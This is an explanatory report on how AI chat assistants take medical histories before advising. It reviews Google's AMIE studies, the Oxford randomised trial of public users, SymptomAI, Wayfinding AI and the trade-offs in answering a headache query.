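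Training a small model this way takes fairly little computing time. For ProMed's 8-billion-parameter model, collecting the dialogues took about 13 hours, and the two stages of training took just under 14 hours on four graphics processors. The trained model needs no more computation to run than the original. Prompting needs no training, but elaborate methods add computation to every consultation. MediQ's best version and MedClarify, for example, run the model several times before each question. However, switching to a new model is easier with prompts, because a trained skill has to be taught again.

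Ding and colleagues found that training a small model worked clearly better than prompting the same model. A company with a strong general model faces a different choice, and the comparisons relevant to that choice are weaker. In Feng and colleagues' study, evaluators compared 100 consultations without knowing which model had written each dialogue. They rated DoctorAgent-RL above GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B for diagnosis, quality of questions and coverage, and GPT-4o came second. But unlike the other models, DoctorAgent-RL had been trained on consultations from the same collection as the test, so some of its lead may come from training on answers that resemble the reference answers.

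ProMed's model matched or beat GPT-4o-mini, which asked more questions when it started with more information. *Doctor-R1* (2025), another system trained on simulated patients, claims that its 8-billion-parameter model outperforms GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. These general models all date from 2024 or 2025, and a current one with good instructions would be harder to beat.

Instructions can also be much more detailed than "ask a question if you need to". Murphy and Saenz point to MAI-DxO, which guides an existing model through forming hypotheses and choosing tests with their costs in mind. It made diagnosis more efficient without retraining. For a developer who already has a strong model, it is sensible to start with a structured prompt that includes a list of red flags clinicians have checked. Training makes more sense for a small model, or where tests show that the prompted model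 still stops asking questions too early.

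## AMIE, a system built for diagnostic conversation

Google has tried both approaches with AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that interviews patients by text chat. Google trained the first version on recorded and simulated consultations. The version that patients used in a Boston clinic in 2025 had no medical fine-tuning and used prompts to guide a general Gemini model through the interview.

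### Practising against itself

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), which Google released as a preprint in 2024, describes the first version of AMIE. The team built it on PaLM 2, an older Google language model, and fine-tuned it on exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and 89,027 transcripts of visits to clinicians in the United States. The transcripts show doctors asking questions and using the answers, which training on single replies leaves out. But they covered only 168 conditions and reasons for visiting, and spoken conversation is full of interruptions, slang and references that make little sense on paper. The average visit also had about 150 turns, far more than most people would type.

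Tu and colleagues therefore used self-play, having AMIE generate its own practice consultations by playing all the parts. For each condition, a program collected 60 web passages about who gets it, what symptoms it causes and how doctors manage it, and AMIE turned the relevant ones into a case. One copy of AMIE played the patient, answering truthfully from the case, while another played the doctor. A third copy, the moderator, ended the conversation when the doctor had given a differential diagnosis and a treatment plan and addressed any remaining questions, or when either speaker said goodbye.

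The training had two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a fourth copy of AMIE acted as a critic. It knew the correct diagnosis and gave the doctor feedback on the conversation. The doctor then interviewed the same patient again from the beginning, and the process ran twice for each case. Suppose the patient has a bleed around the brain, and the doctor asks where the headache is and how bad it is, then suggests a migraine. The critic might point out that the doctor never asked how the pain began, and on the next attempt the doctor would ask.

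In the outer loop, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned AMIE on the improved conversations, then used the new version in the inner loop to produce more. Each round produced 11,686 conversations, four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones. The researchers discarded those in which the doctor hadn't reached an accurate differential diagnosis. AMIE learned by imitating the successful interviews, whereas a system trained by reinforcement learning also learns from the bad ones.

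On its second attempt, the doctor could still read the first conversation, which contained much of what the patient would say, so a question that looks perceptive in the improved transcript may partly reflect those earlier answers. Every practice conversation also had to end with a differential diagnosis and a plan, which Tu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for some conditions in a text chat. AMIE would therefore have had little practice at concluding that questions alone weren't enough to reach a diagnosis. The inner loop did improve the conversations on four measures of clinical skill, according to an automated rater whose scores agreed well with specialists' ratings.

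### Three steps before each reply

Before sending a patient any message, the first version of AMIE went through three steps, each using the results of the one before:

1. Analysis: AMIE summarised the symptoms and relevant history, listed possible diagnoses and noted which missing facts would make the diagnosis more accurate. It also assessed its confidence and the urgency of the case.
2. Drafting: It wrote a reply with further questions, or presented its diagnoses if it was confident enough. If necessary, it recommended immediate action, such as going to an emergency department.
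3. Revision: It checked the draft for factual mistakes about the patient, needless repetition, lack of empathy and unclear formatting, then rewrote it.

For the earlier headache message, the first step should show that information is missing about how the pain began, whether the user is pregnant and what medicines they take. In the second step, AMIE can then ask about the most important gap. An ordinary assistant could do the same, but it can also start writing advice without listing what information is missing.

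### Physicians and actors in a text chat

Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with physicians using the format of medical schools' practical exams, in which actors play patients. They used 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the United Kingdom. An actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each consultation was a text chat of up to 20 minutes. AMIE and the physician then each listed three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed a plan, and three specialists rated the results.

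AMIE's lists were more accurate than the physicians', whether the researchers counted only the first diagnosis or all ten. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation, and the actors did on 25 of 26. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly on whether AMIE or the physician had made anything up, or on whether they had made an appropriate recommendation about escalating the patient's care, which is often what someone at home most needs to know.

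The format suited AMIE better than the physicians. Doctors rarely take a history by typing, and these physicians had only two practice sessions, while Tu and colleagues had trained AMIE for this kind of conversation. AMIE's messages were also much longer, which may have made it seem more caring and helped some of the actors guess which one was AMIE.

Only ten of the scenarios described someone with no new illness of concern, although much of a primary care physician's work is ruling illness out. None of the scenarios involved children or psychiatric problems. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy.

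### Gathering facts and interpreting them

AMIE may have diagnosed patients more accurately than the physicians because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. To find out which, Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose the same patients from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. These diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and both sets were more accurate than the physicians'. The physicians had evidently obtained the facts AMIE needed, so AMIE's advantage came mainly from interpreting them.

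The lengths of the conversations fit this explanation. AMIE and the physicians took a similar number of turns and drew a similar number of words from the actors. The researchers also cut the conversations off at various points and had AMIE diagnose from the part before the cut. The first ten turns usually contained enough information for an accurate list of diagnoses, whether AMIE or a physician had asked the questions, and neither was clearly faster.

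Yet the specialists had rated AMIE's history taking higher, perhaps because its questions looked more systematic in writing. Models in AIPatient Arena also scored well for questioning skill while missing much of the history. Tu and colleagues' result also resembles that of MedDDC-Eval, where using a shared reader removed most of the differences between models.

An automated rater scored the diagnoses in this comparison. AMIE's scores were clearly better than the physicians' only when the rater counted more than the first three diagnoses on each list. Diagnostic accuracy also doesn't show whether AMIE or the physicians asked about pregnancy or blood thinners.

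### Later versions

Google next changed how AMIE keeps track of an interview. The system maintains a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft plan. It uses these to choose its questions and decide when to move to the next phase of the conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) credits this design to an earlier version by Saab and colleagues.

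A version of AMIE for managing illness over several visits uses two agents. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, one agent talks to the patient while the other checks the case against medical guidelines more slowly in the background. In a test with 21 physicians and 100 simulated cases, AMIE's plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the physicians.

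Guardrailed AMIE separates history taking from advice. It ends the conversation once it has taken a sufficient history and gives its differential diagnosis and plan only to a supervising physician. Brodeur and colleagues report that, in simulated consultations, its histories, differential diagnoses and plans were better than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians.

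Barring a system from advising patients prevents it from giving advice too early. This would be hard to copy in an ordinary chat assistant, because there is usually no physician waiting to receive the history. The user would answer a series of questions and get nothing back. Any rule against giving advice would also need an exception for emergencies.

### Real patients in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with patients who had booked urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The study ran from April to November 2025 and appeared as a preprint in March 2026. Schaekermann (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

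The patients chatted with AMIE on their own computers up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took them through five phases, each with its own prompts:

1. Intake: AMIE introduces itself and asks for basic details and the chief complaint.
2. History taking: It chooses questions according to the diagnoses it is considering and the facts it still lacks, instead of following a script.
3. Diagnostic validation: It tries to tell the remaining diagnoses apart, then summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.
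4. Assessment: It presents possible diagnoses and next steps for the patient to discuss with a clinician.
5. Wrap-up: It checks that the patient has understood and answers further questions, sometimes revising its assessment.

AMIE gives advice after taking the history, and its summary in the third phase lets patients add anything they left out. AMIE can still change its assessment in the last phase if an important fact comes up.

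Of the 114 patients who started, 100 completed the chat, and 98 of those also attended their appointments. Seven did not finish because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study protocol, and another five because the system failed. The remaining two had to leave because the conversation turned to topics the study excluded, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. In both cases, the complaint recorded for the appointment differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. An assistant that answers the chief complaint immediately would be unlikely to discover this.

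AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats. It then became too slow, so the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a small loss in performance. The main results combine chats from both models.

### What the supervisors added

A physician watched every chat live over a video call and had to stop it if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 chats met these criteria. With a sample of that size, the true rate of chats that meet them could still be as high as about 3%, even among similar patients under the same supervision.

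Although there were no stops, Brodeur and colleagues report in the preprint that supervisors made remarks to patients on three occasions. One supervisor clarified a patient's symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another clarified when a patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected a mistake by AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future.

The journal version has a higher count than the earlier three, and it isn't clear why. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination, meaning a false statement by the model, and clinical clarifications in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* says that in these clarifications, supervisors added missing clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts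 the total at up to six chats. It would be five if the hallucination occurred in a chat that also needed clarification. The later figure is safer to use than the earlier one.

A supervisor had something to correct or add in roughly one chat in 20, even though AMIE is designed to look for missing facts before giving an assessment. That rate is low, and some of the additions may not have affected the patient's care. But the supervisor who checked for an emergency was doing the most important part of history taking when a complaint sounds ordinary, and a person using a chat assistant at home has nobody to do this.

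The study was also a limited test of safety because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. No participant had to go to an emergency department after the chat, so AMIE's ability to direct a patient there remains untested in practice. The study also excluded known pregnancies. It therefore provides little evidence about dangerous causes or pregnancy, two of the main concerns in the headache example.

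### The quality of the histories

Three physicians who hadn't supervised the chat reviewed each transcript. They gave AMIE the highest rating for exploring the presenting complaint in 97 of 98 cases. The few unfavourable ratings concerned the patient's background, with four for family history, two for past illnesses and one for medicines. In 43 cases, the reviewers considered it acceptable to leave out family history.

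These results are much better than those in AIPatient Arena, where even GPT-5.5 rarely asked properly about past illnesses, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. In AIPatient Arena, an evaluator could check each consultation against the patient's record. The reviewers in the clinic had no complete list of what a patient could have told AMIE, and they were judging how well it had questioned someone with a single urgent complaint.

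Patients also rated the conversations favourably on most points, though less highly than the physicians did. Fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. This matters for history taking because people may withhold embarrassing facts from a system they don't trust. The patients also knew a physician was watching, which could have made them more careful about what they typed and more generous in their ratings.

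### Diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians reviewed the patient's records, without seeing AMIE's output, to establish the final diagnosis. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 55 of 98 cases (56%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and among the first seven in 88 (90%). These figures include close matches, and eight of the 88 were very close to the final diagnosis but not exact.

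The 90% figure may be slightly too high. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the cases, and many of these diagnoses were the judgement of the physician who had seen the patient. That physician had access to AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced the diagnosis researchers later checked it against. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the cases without a confirming test, although they may also have been easier. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases with one, so this influence is unlikely to explain most of the result.

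A list of seven possibilities may also be more useful to a physician than to a patient. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that the clinician considered one patient's chat somewhat harmful because AMIE's list included lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, which might have increased the patient's anxiety.

Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's differential diagnoses and treatment plans with the physicians'. Reviewers rated them without being told who had written each one. The table shows how many of the 98 cases received the highest rating. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

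| | AMIE | Physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 59 | 66 | 0.6 |
| Plan is appropriate | 64 | 74 | 0.1 |
| Plan is safe | 86 | 87 | 1.0 |
| Plan is practical | 73 | 91 | 0.003 |
| Plan is cost-effective | 66 | 86 | 0.004 |

The physicians' plans were clearly more practical and cost-effective, while the other differences could be due to chance. When the reviewers compared each pair of differential diagnoses directly, they judged 67 of the 98 pairs equal. They preferred the physician's in 18 cases and AMIE's in 13.

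AMIE therefore lost the large advantage it had over physicians in the study with actors. This time, the physicians could examine their patients, speak to them and read their medical records. Many had also read AMIE's transcript. AMIE had only what the patient typed. With less information, it makes sense to consider more diagnoses and suggest more tests, which raises costs. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the gap in practicality and cost. The study compared AMIE with physicians working under normal conditions, so it doesn't show who took the better history.

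Editing the texts before review could also have affected the results. To hide who wrote what, the researchers shortened the two differential diagnoses in each case to the same length, which usually meant cutting AMIE's. A language model rewrote all the plans in the same format, with exactly two steps each for tests, treatment and follow-up. In a check of 30 cases, reviewers flagged three clinically important changes to AMIE's output and none to the physicians'.

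The disguise only partly worked. Reviewers guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

### Whether it helped the appointment

The physicians completed surveys after 60 of the 98 appointments. They had read AMIE's transcript or summary before 44 of these appointments. They found it helpful in 33 cases and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. In interviews, physicians compared AMIE's work to that of a third-year medical student and said they could spend more of the appointment checking facts instead of gathering them.

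That is encouraging for a system that prepares patients for an appointment, but 33 is only a third of the appointments, and physicians who hadn't found the transcript useful may have been less likely to complete the survey. Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no control group to show whether appointments went better than they would have without it. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that the study can't support numerical claims about AMIE's benefits over usual care. The title of Google's October announcement suggests that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians, which is more than this design can justify.

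Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. One of the two physicians who judged whether AMIE's list contained the right diagnosis was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. The team registered its plans in advance and used physicians from the hospital as supervisors and reviewers, which reduces the risk of bias. An independent group would still need to repeat the study, preferably at another clinic and with some patients randomly assigned to the usual process.

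The study also included only adults who were already patients of the clinic, had a laptop or desktop computer, and had English listed as their primary language in their records. Just over half were under 50, although most people with urgent care appointments at the clinic were over 60. Older patients were therefore underrepresented, though they may need the most careful history. Supervisors noticed that they often took longer because they typed slowly or had long medication lists.

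### How the working diagnosis changed

AMIE recorded a differential diagnosis after every turn, with a probability for each condition, so Brodeur and colleagues could see what effect its questions had. They divided the chats into 55 in which the final diagnosis ended up first on the list and 43 in which it didn't. In 33 of those 43, it was lower on the list.

The successful chats were already much more accurate than the others after the first turn, and they improved as AMIE asked more questions. The others ended about as accurate as they started. The researchers compare this to premature closure, in which a physician settles on a diagnosis too early and fails to reconsider it. Another possible explanation is that some of these cases couldn't be diagnosed without an examination or a test. Grouping the chats by how they ended also makes the contrast look stronger.

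In both groups, AMIE assigned a higher probability to its leading diagnosis as the chat went on, and the entropy of its list fell by a similar amount. Its rising confidence therefore didn't indicate whether it was getting closer to the right answer. Another version of Gemini judged the accuracy at each turn, so the exact accuracy values are uncertain, but the confidence scores came directly from AMIE's records.

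This is a problem for systems such as MediQ's best method and MedClarify, which stop asking questions once their confidence is high enough. In a chat like the 43 less successful ones, more questions could make the system confident enough to stop without improving its diagnosis. Asking about red flags first would at least limit the danger.

### What this means for ordinary assistants

AMIE's developers refined the clinic version's prompts and phases using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with simulated patients. They also turned on the model's extra reasoning before each reply. They did this without fine-tuning the model, which is good evidence that a general model from 2025 already had the knowledge and conversational ability to take a reasonable history from most patients in a selected group.

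It doesn't show that the same model would take a history without those instructions. Half of the clinic chats ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rarely began with a question when Sayres and colleagues tested it in its ordinary form. The people and settings differed, but a gap this large suggests that an assistant's failure to ask questions often has more to do with how its developer sets it up than with what the model can do. Google has also built Wayfinding AI, a consumer prototype that asks questions.

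The study also doesn't show that medical training is unnecessary. Brodeur and colleagues didn't compare the prompted model with a fine-tuned one, and the first AMIE used a much weaker base model, so comparing the two versions can't show whether the training is needed either. Google hasn't released AMIE's prompts, so other developers can copy its general structure but not the exact system that patients used.

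Developers of ordinary assistants would also have to adapt that structure to a different kind of conversation. AMIE's patients had good reasons to keep answering its questions. They had agreed to an interview, had an appointment coming up and were paid $25, later raised to $50 because recruitment was slow. An ordinary assistant has to work out from the first message whether to take a history, and then persuade a user who expected an immediate answer to reply to its questions.

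## What happens with real users

AMIE's patients had an appointment to prepare for and a physician watching the chat. Most people who ask a chat assistant about a symptom have neither and must decide for themselves what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

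### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

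The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from Cohere that searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each one, they chose a course of action and named the conditions that influenced their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

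| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

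The paper's abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's. That is accurate for the course of action, but the control group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times higher, which implies that a little under half of its responses included one. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

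### Where the right answer got lost

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked, and the other nine never did.

In one of these chats, a participant whose scenario was about gallstones didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted *New York Times* report. All participants had the full scenario in front of them, so they left facts out because they didn't know which ones mattered. Someone at home has the same problem, and may also not have noticed some of the facts.

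In other chats, the model misinterpreted the participants' messages. Twice it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, "pre-eclampsia" in one chat and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two more, it first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details.

The most striking failure involved the scenario about a bleed around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person sent to hospital had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a medically important difference. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, contrasts that person's "worst headache ever" with the other's "terrible" one, which makes the two descriptions seem to differ only in wording. GPT-4o didn't ask the second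 person about onset, a question that could have led to the right advice. The symptoms that person had reported were already reason enough for an urgent assessment, so the model also misjudged the information it had.

Participants often left out correct conditions that the models had suggested. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of chats, roughly twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

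### How much better questions could help

The share of cases with a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the chat, from 94.9% to 69%, and by at least another 34 points between the chat and the participant's final answer. As a rough estimate, better questioning could directly recover only the first drop.

Suppose better questions led the assistant to name a relevant condition in 94.9% of chats, but participants still passed on only half of what it told them. Participants would then name a relevant condition in about 48% of cases, which would close around a fifth of the gap and bring them roughly level with the control group. If they passed on every additional relevant condition that the better questions produced, the improvement would be 26 points, a little over two-fifths of the gap.

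The true figure could be lower, because misread messages caused some of the first loss. It could also be higher, because a good history lets an assistant suggest one or two conditions with some confidence, and a shorter list is easier to choose from, though the trial didn't test that.

Better questions would have helped less with choosing a course of action. Even when the models had every fact, they chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, about 12 or 13 percentage points more than the people using them. The models needed better judgement about urgency as well as better histories.

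### Simulated users did not predict the failures

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. It read each scenario, asked one of the three models for help and answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results.

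The simulation was too optimistic by an amount that varied between scenarios, so it couldn't show developers where people would struggle. How well simulated users named conditions in a scenario had no relationship to how well people did, and for the course of action the relationship was weak. The simulated users were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong.

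This is a serious problem for the tests of whole consultations described earlier, which rely on simulated patients. The result doesn't transfer exactly, because the patients in those tests only answer questions, whereas Bean and colleagues' simulated users also had to interpret the advice. It also comes from one model with one set of instructions. Still, a developer can't assume that an assistant that does well with simulated patients will do well with people. Exam questions were no better a guide to how people would do. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%.

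### OpenAI's reply and the newer models

The trial took place between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company had since phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions. According to company data, they were also about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That improvement is relevant, but its size depends on the starting rate, which the report doesn't give. For example, a rate of 5% would have risen to 30%, and a rate of 10% to 60%.

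CNA also quotes a Stanford researcher, Ethan Goh, who notes that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up case. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants. They accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but doubt whether the improvement would carry over to people using them. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the trial adds that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems with triage. One such study, Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, involved no human users, so it can't show whether people get better results with newer models.

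No comparable trial with models released in 2026 seems to have been published yet. The Oxford team plans to repeat its study over time and in other countries and languages, according to Newsmax.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test, without human users, of how newer models open a conversation. In July 2026, four scripted complaints were sent to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first reply already gave home-care advice in 9 of the 12 conversations. It also asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in 8 of the 12, so these models often ask and advise in the same message.

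When one patient opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", none of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. The patient later turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask before advising. With that instruction, all 12 first replies asked at least three relevant questions and none gave home-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The researchers picked the four cases to demonstrate the problem and ran each one once, so the counts don't show how often it happens.

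### A trial with people's own symptoms

The best evidence that questions help with real complaints comes from Google's SymptomAI study. From June 2025 to April 2026, Breda and colleagues invited Fitbit users in the United States to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant, assigned at random. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model:

- One let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chat assistant does.
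- Two asked the standard history questions, either in fixed form or with the freedom to skip irrelevant ones.
- Two chose their own questions. One of these gave an updated list of possible diagnoses at every turn, and the other gave its list only at the end.

Participants could later report the diagnosis a clinician had given them, and the researchers checked whether it was among the assistant's top five. The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and each of the four was more accurate than it. The two versions that asked standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions were right in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

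So an assistant may not need a sophisticated way of choosing questions, as long as it asks some. But the study measured the assistant's diagnosis, not what people understood or did next, and more than half of the loss in accuracy among the Oxford participants occurred at that later stage. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation had a usable diagnosis to compare. The accuracy figures also leave out people who gave up, so they can't show whether the questions drove anyone away.

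### What people thought of being questioned

Sayres and colleagues held three rounds of one-hour interviews while developing Wayfinding AI, their version of Gemini that asks questions. The 33 participants, all in the United States, used different versions to explore a health question of their own.

The ten people in the first round all wanted to understand a symptom. Each tried one version that answered immediately and then asked questions, and another that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred the version that asked first. One said it "feels more like the way it would work if you talk to a doctor". Nine answered at least one question from the version that replied immediately, and all ten answered questions from the other. Some were less happy when they wanted to know how to manage a condition, because they had to keep prompting before they got anything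 useful.

The second round included people who weren't asking about the cause of a symptom. Six participants preferred the version trained to ask questions, three preferred ordinary Gemini and one had no preference. Those who chose ordinary Gemini mostly felt their question didn't need narrowing down, and they stopped after one or two turns. Participants in this round said they liked long replies, but almost nobody answered the questions buried in them. Thorough answers may therefore satisfy people but make them less likely to notice the assistant's questions.

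In the third round, the researchers put the answer in a separate column beside the questions. Six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column, which one of them found "less confusing". When the answer was initially hidden behind a button, some didn't realise they could open it, and everyone preferred to have it visible.

In one conversation from the first round, a man asked about the normal range for platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting. The assistant's first reply included three questions, one of them about medicines. He answered only the first, giving his platelet count. Asking three questions at once delayed the most important answer, because he kept answering one question from each set and didn't mention until his fifth message that he was taking hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers the platelet count. The assistant then misread the order of two test results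 and told him his count was rising when it had fallen, and he had to correct the mistake himself.

### Preferred, but not for next time

The final study compared the two-column Wayfinding AI with ordinary Gemini. Each of 130 people used both for at least three minutes, in random order, to explore a health question of their own. They didn't know which was which.

When participants rated each assistant separately, they were more satisfied with Wayfinding AI on five of six measures, including helpfulness and how efficiently they got useful information. In a direct comparison, they preferred it for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, tailoring to their situation and understanding of their goal. But they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal, or which assistant they would use for a future topic.

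That last result is important for a developer. People can appreciate good questions without wanting to go through them every time.

Conversations about the cause of a symptom lasted 4.96 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with ordinary Gemini. For other topics, they lasted 3.43 and 4.44 turns respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. People were evidently willing to continue when the questions had an obvious purpose. However, the study told them to spend a few minutes on each assistant, and most had a university degree. The assistants also had different layouts, so the questions may not fully explain the results. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether conversations that felt more personal led to better decisions.

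### How many questions people answer before leaving

Studies of online shopping have counted how many questions people answer. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered a median of seven questions while a system tried to identify a product, and most stopped because it had found the right one. The 26 crowd workers in *Learning to Ask* (2024) answered a median of ten, although on average they said they were willing to answer six. About 12% of their answers were wrong, and they were unsure of another 11%. People probably make at least as many mistakes when they describe a pain.

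Completion rates for online health questions vary widely. *Real-World Evidence Shows Gaps in Awareness, Medical Help-Seeking, and Diagnosis* reports that 94% of the 3,546 people who opened a questionnaire about menstrual symptoms finished it. After the first few questions, people in more pain were no more likely to quit than those in less pain. *User experience of a family health history chatbot* found that 39% of 11,065 people reached the end. More people left during the introduction (about a third) than during the questions about cancer in the family (12%).

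The order of questions also affects whether people finish answering them. In *The effect of question order on outcomes*, a randomised trial, 52% of 7,334 people seeking help online with their drinking abandoned a questionnaire. They were less likely to abandon it if it asked first about how much they drank rather than about their quality of life. For a headache, this suggests asking about the pain first and leaving family history for later, if the assistant needs it at all.

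Even people with urgent problems may not finish answering questions. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that of the 6,300 people who answered the first triage question on the way to a crisis service, only 43% completed the triage. In SymptomAI, 35% of the 40,000 enrolled participants, who were unpaid, completed a conversation.

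None of these studies measured how many people leave a chat assistant because it asked them a question instead of answering theirs. The earlier calculations suggested that a message containing only a question is worthwhile if more than about 60% to 70% of people reply. These completion rates fall on both sides of that range, so a developer would need to measure how many of its own users reply.

### Three replies to the headache message

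When a user asks "I've had a bad headache since yesterday, what should I take?", an assistant could ask all its questions first, give a provisional answer with one or two questions, or write a full answer that covers several possibilities.

| | Questions first | Provisional answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | Asks about onset, fever, stiff neck, head injury, pregnancy and medicines, over several turns | Asks whether the pain peaked within a minute and whether there is a fever or stiff neck, says when to get emergency care, and suggests paracetamol unless the user has liver disease | Explains tension headache, migraine and rarer causes, then lists painkillers, exceptions and warning signs |
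| Delay before advice | Several turns | None for basic advice | None |
| Privacy | User types about six personal facts | User types two or three | User types nothing more |
| How it can miss an emergency | User leaves before getting any advice | User takes the painkiller and ignores the questions | User doesn't recognise their own case in the list |

Two findings support asking everything first. Eight people in Sayres and colleagues' first round preferred to wait, and diagnoses in SymptomAI were more accurate with this approach. It suits someone with a new, unexplained symptom and a few minutes to spare, especially if they have an appointment coming up. Its weakness is that some people leave before they get any advice. If 2% of the people who write in about a headache have a dangerous cause, as in the earlier example, and four in ten don't reply to the questions, eight in every thousand have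 a dangerous cause and get no advice.

The full answer suits people who want general information, like those who preferred ordinary Gemini in the second round, and people who won't share personal details or will read only one message. For a symptom, though, the Oxford trial is strong evidence against relying on it, because participants were poor at picking the right condition from a list. Hua and colleagues give an example from July 2026. In reply to the message about vomiting, ChatGPT recommended fluids and bland food, then listed reasons to seek urgent care, including "significant underlying medical conditions". A person with diabetes who read that far and realised this applied to them would have received the right advice. ChatGPT asked about medical conditions only at the end, in the third of four questions.

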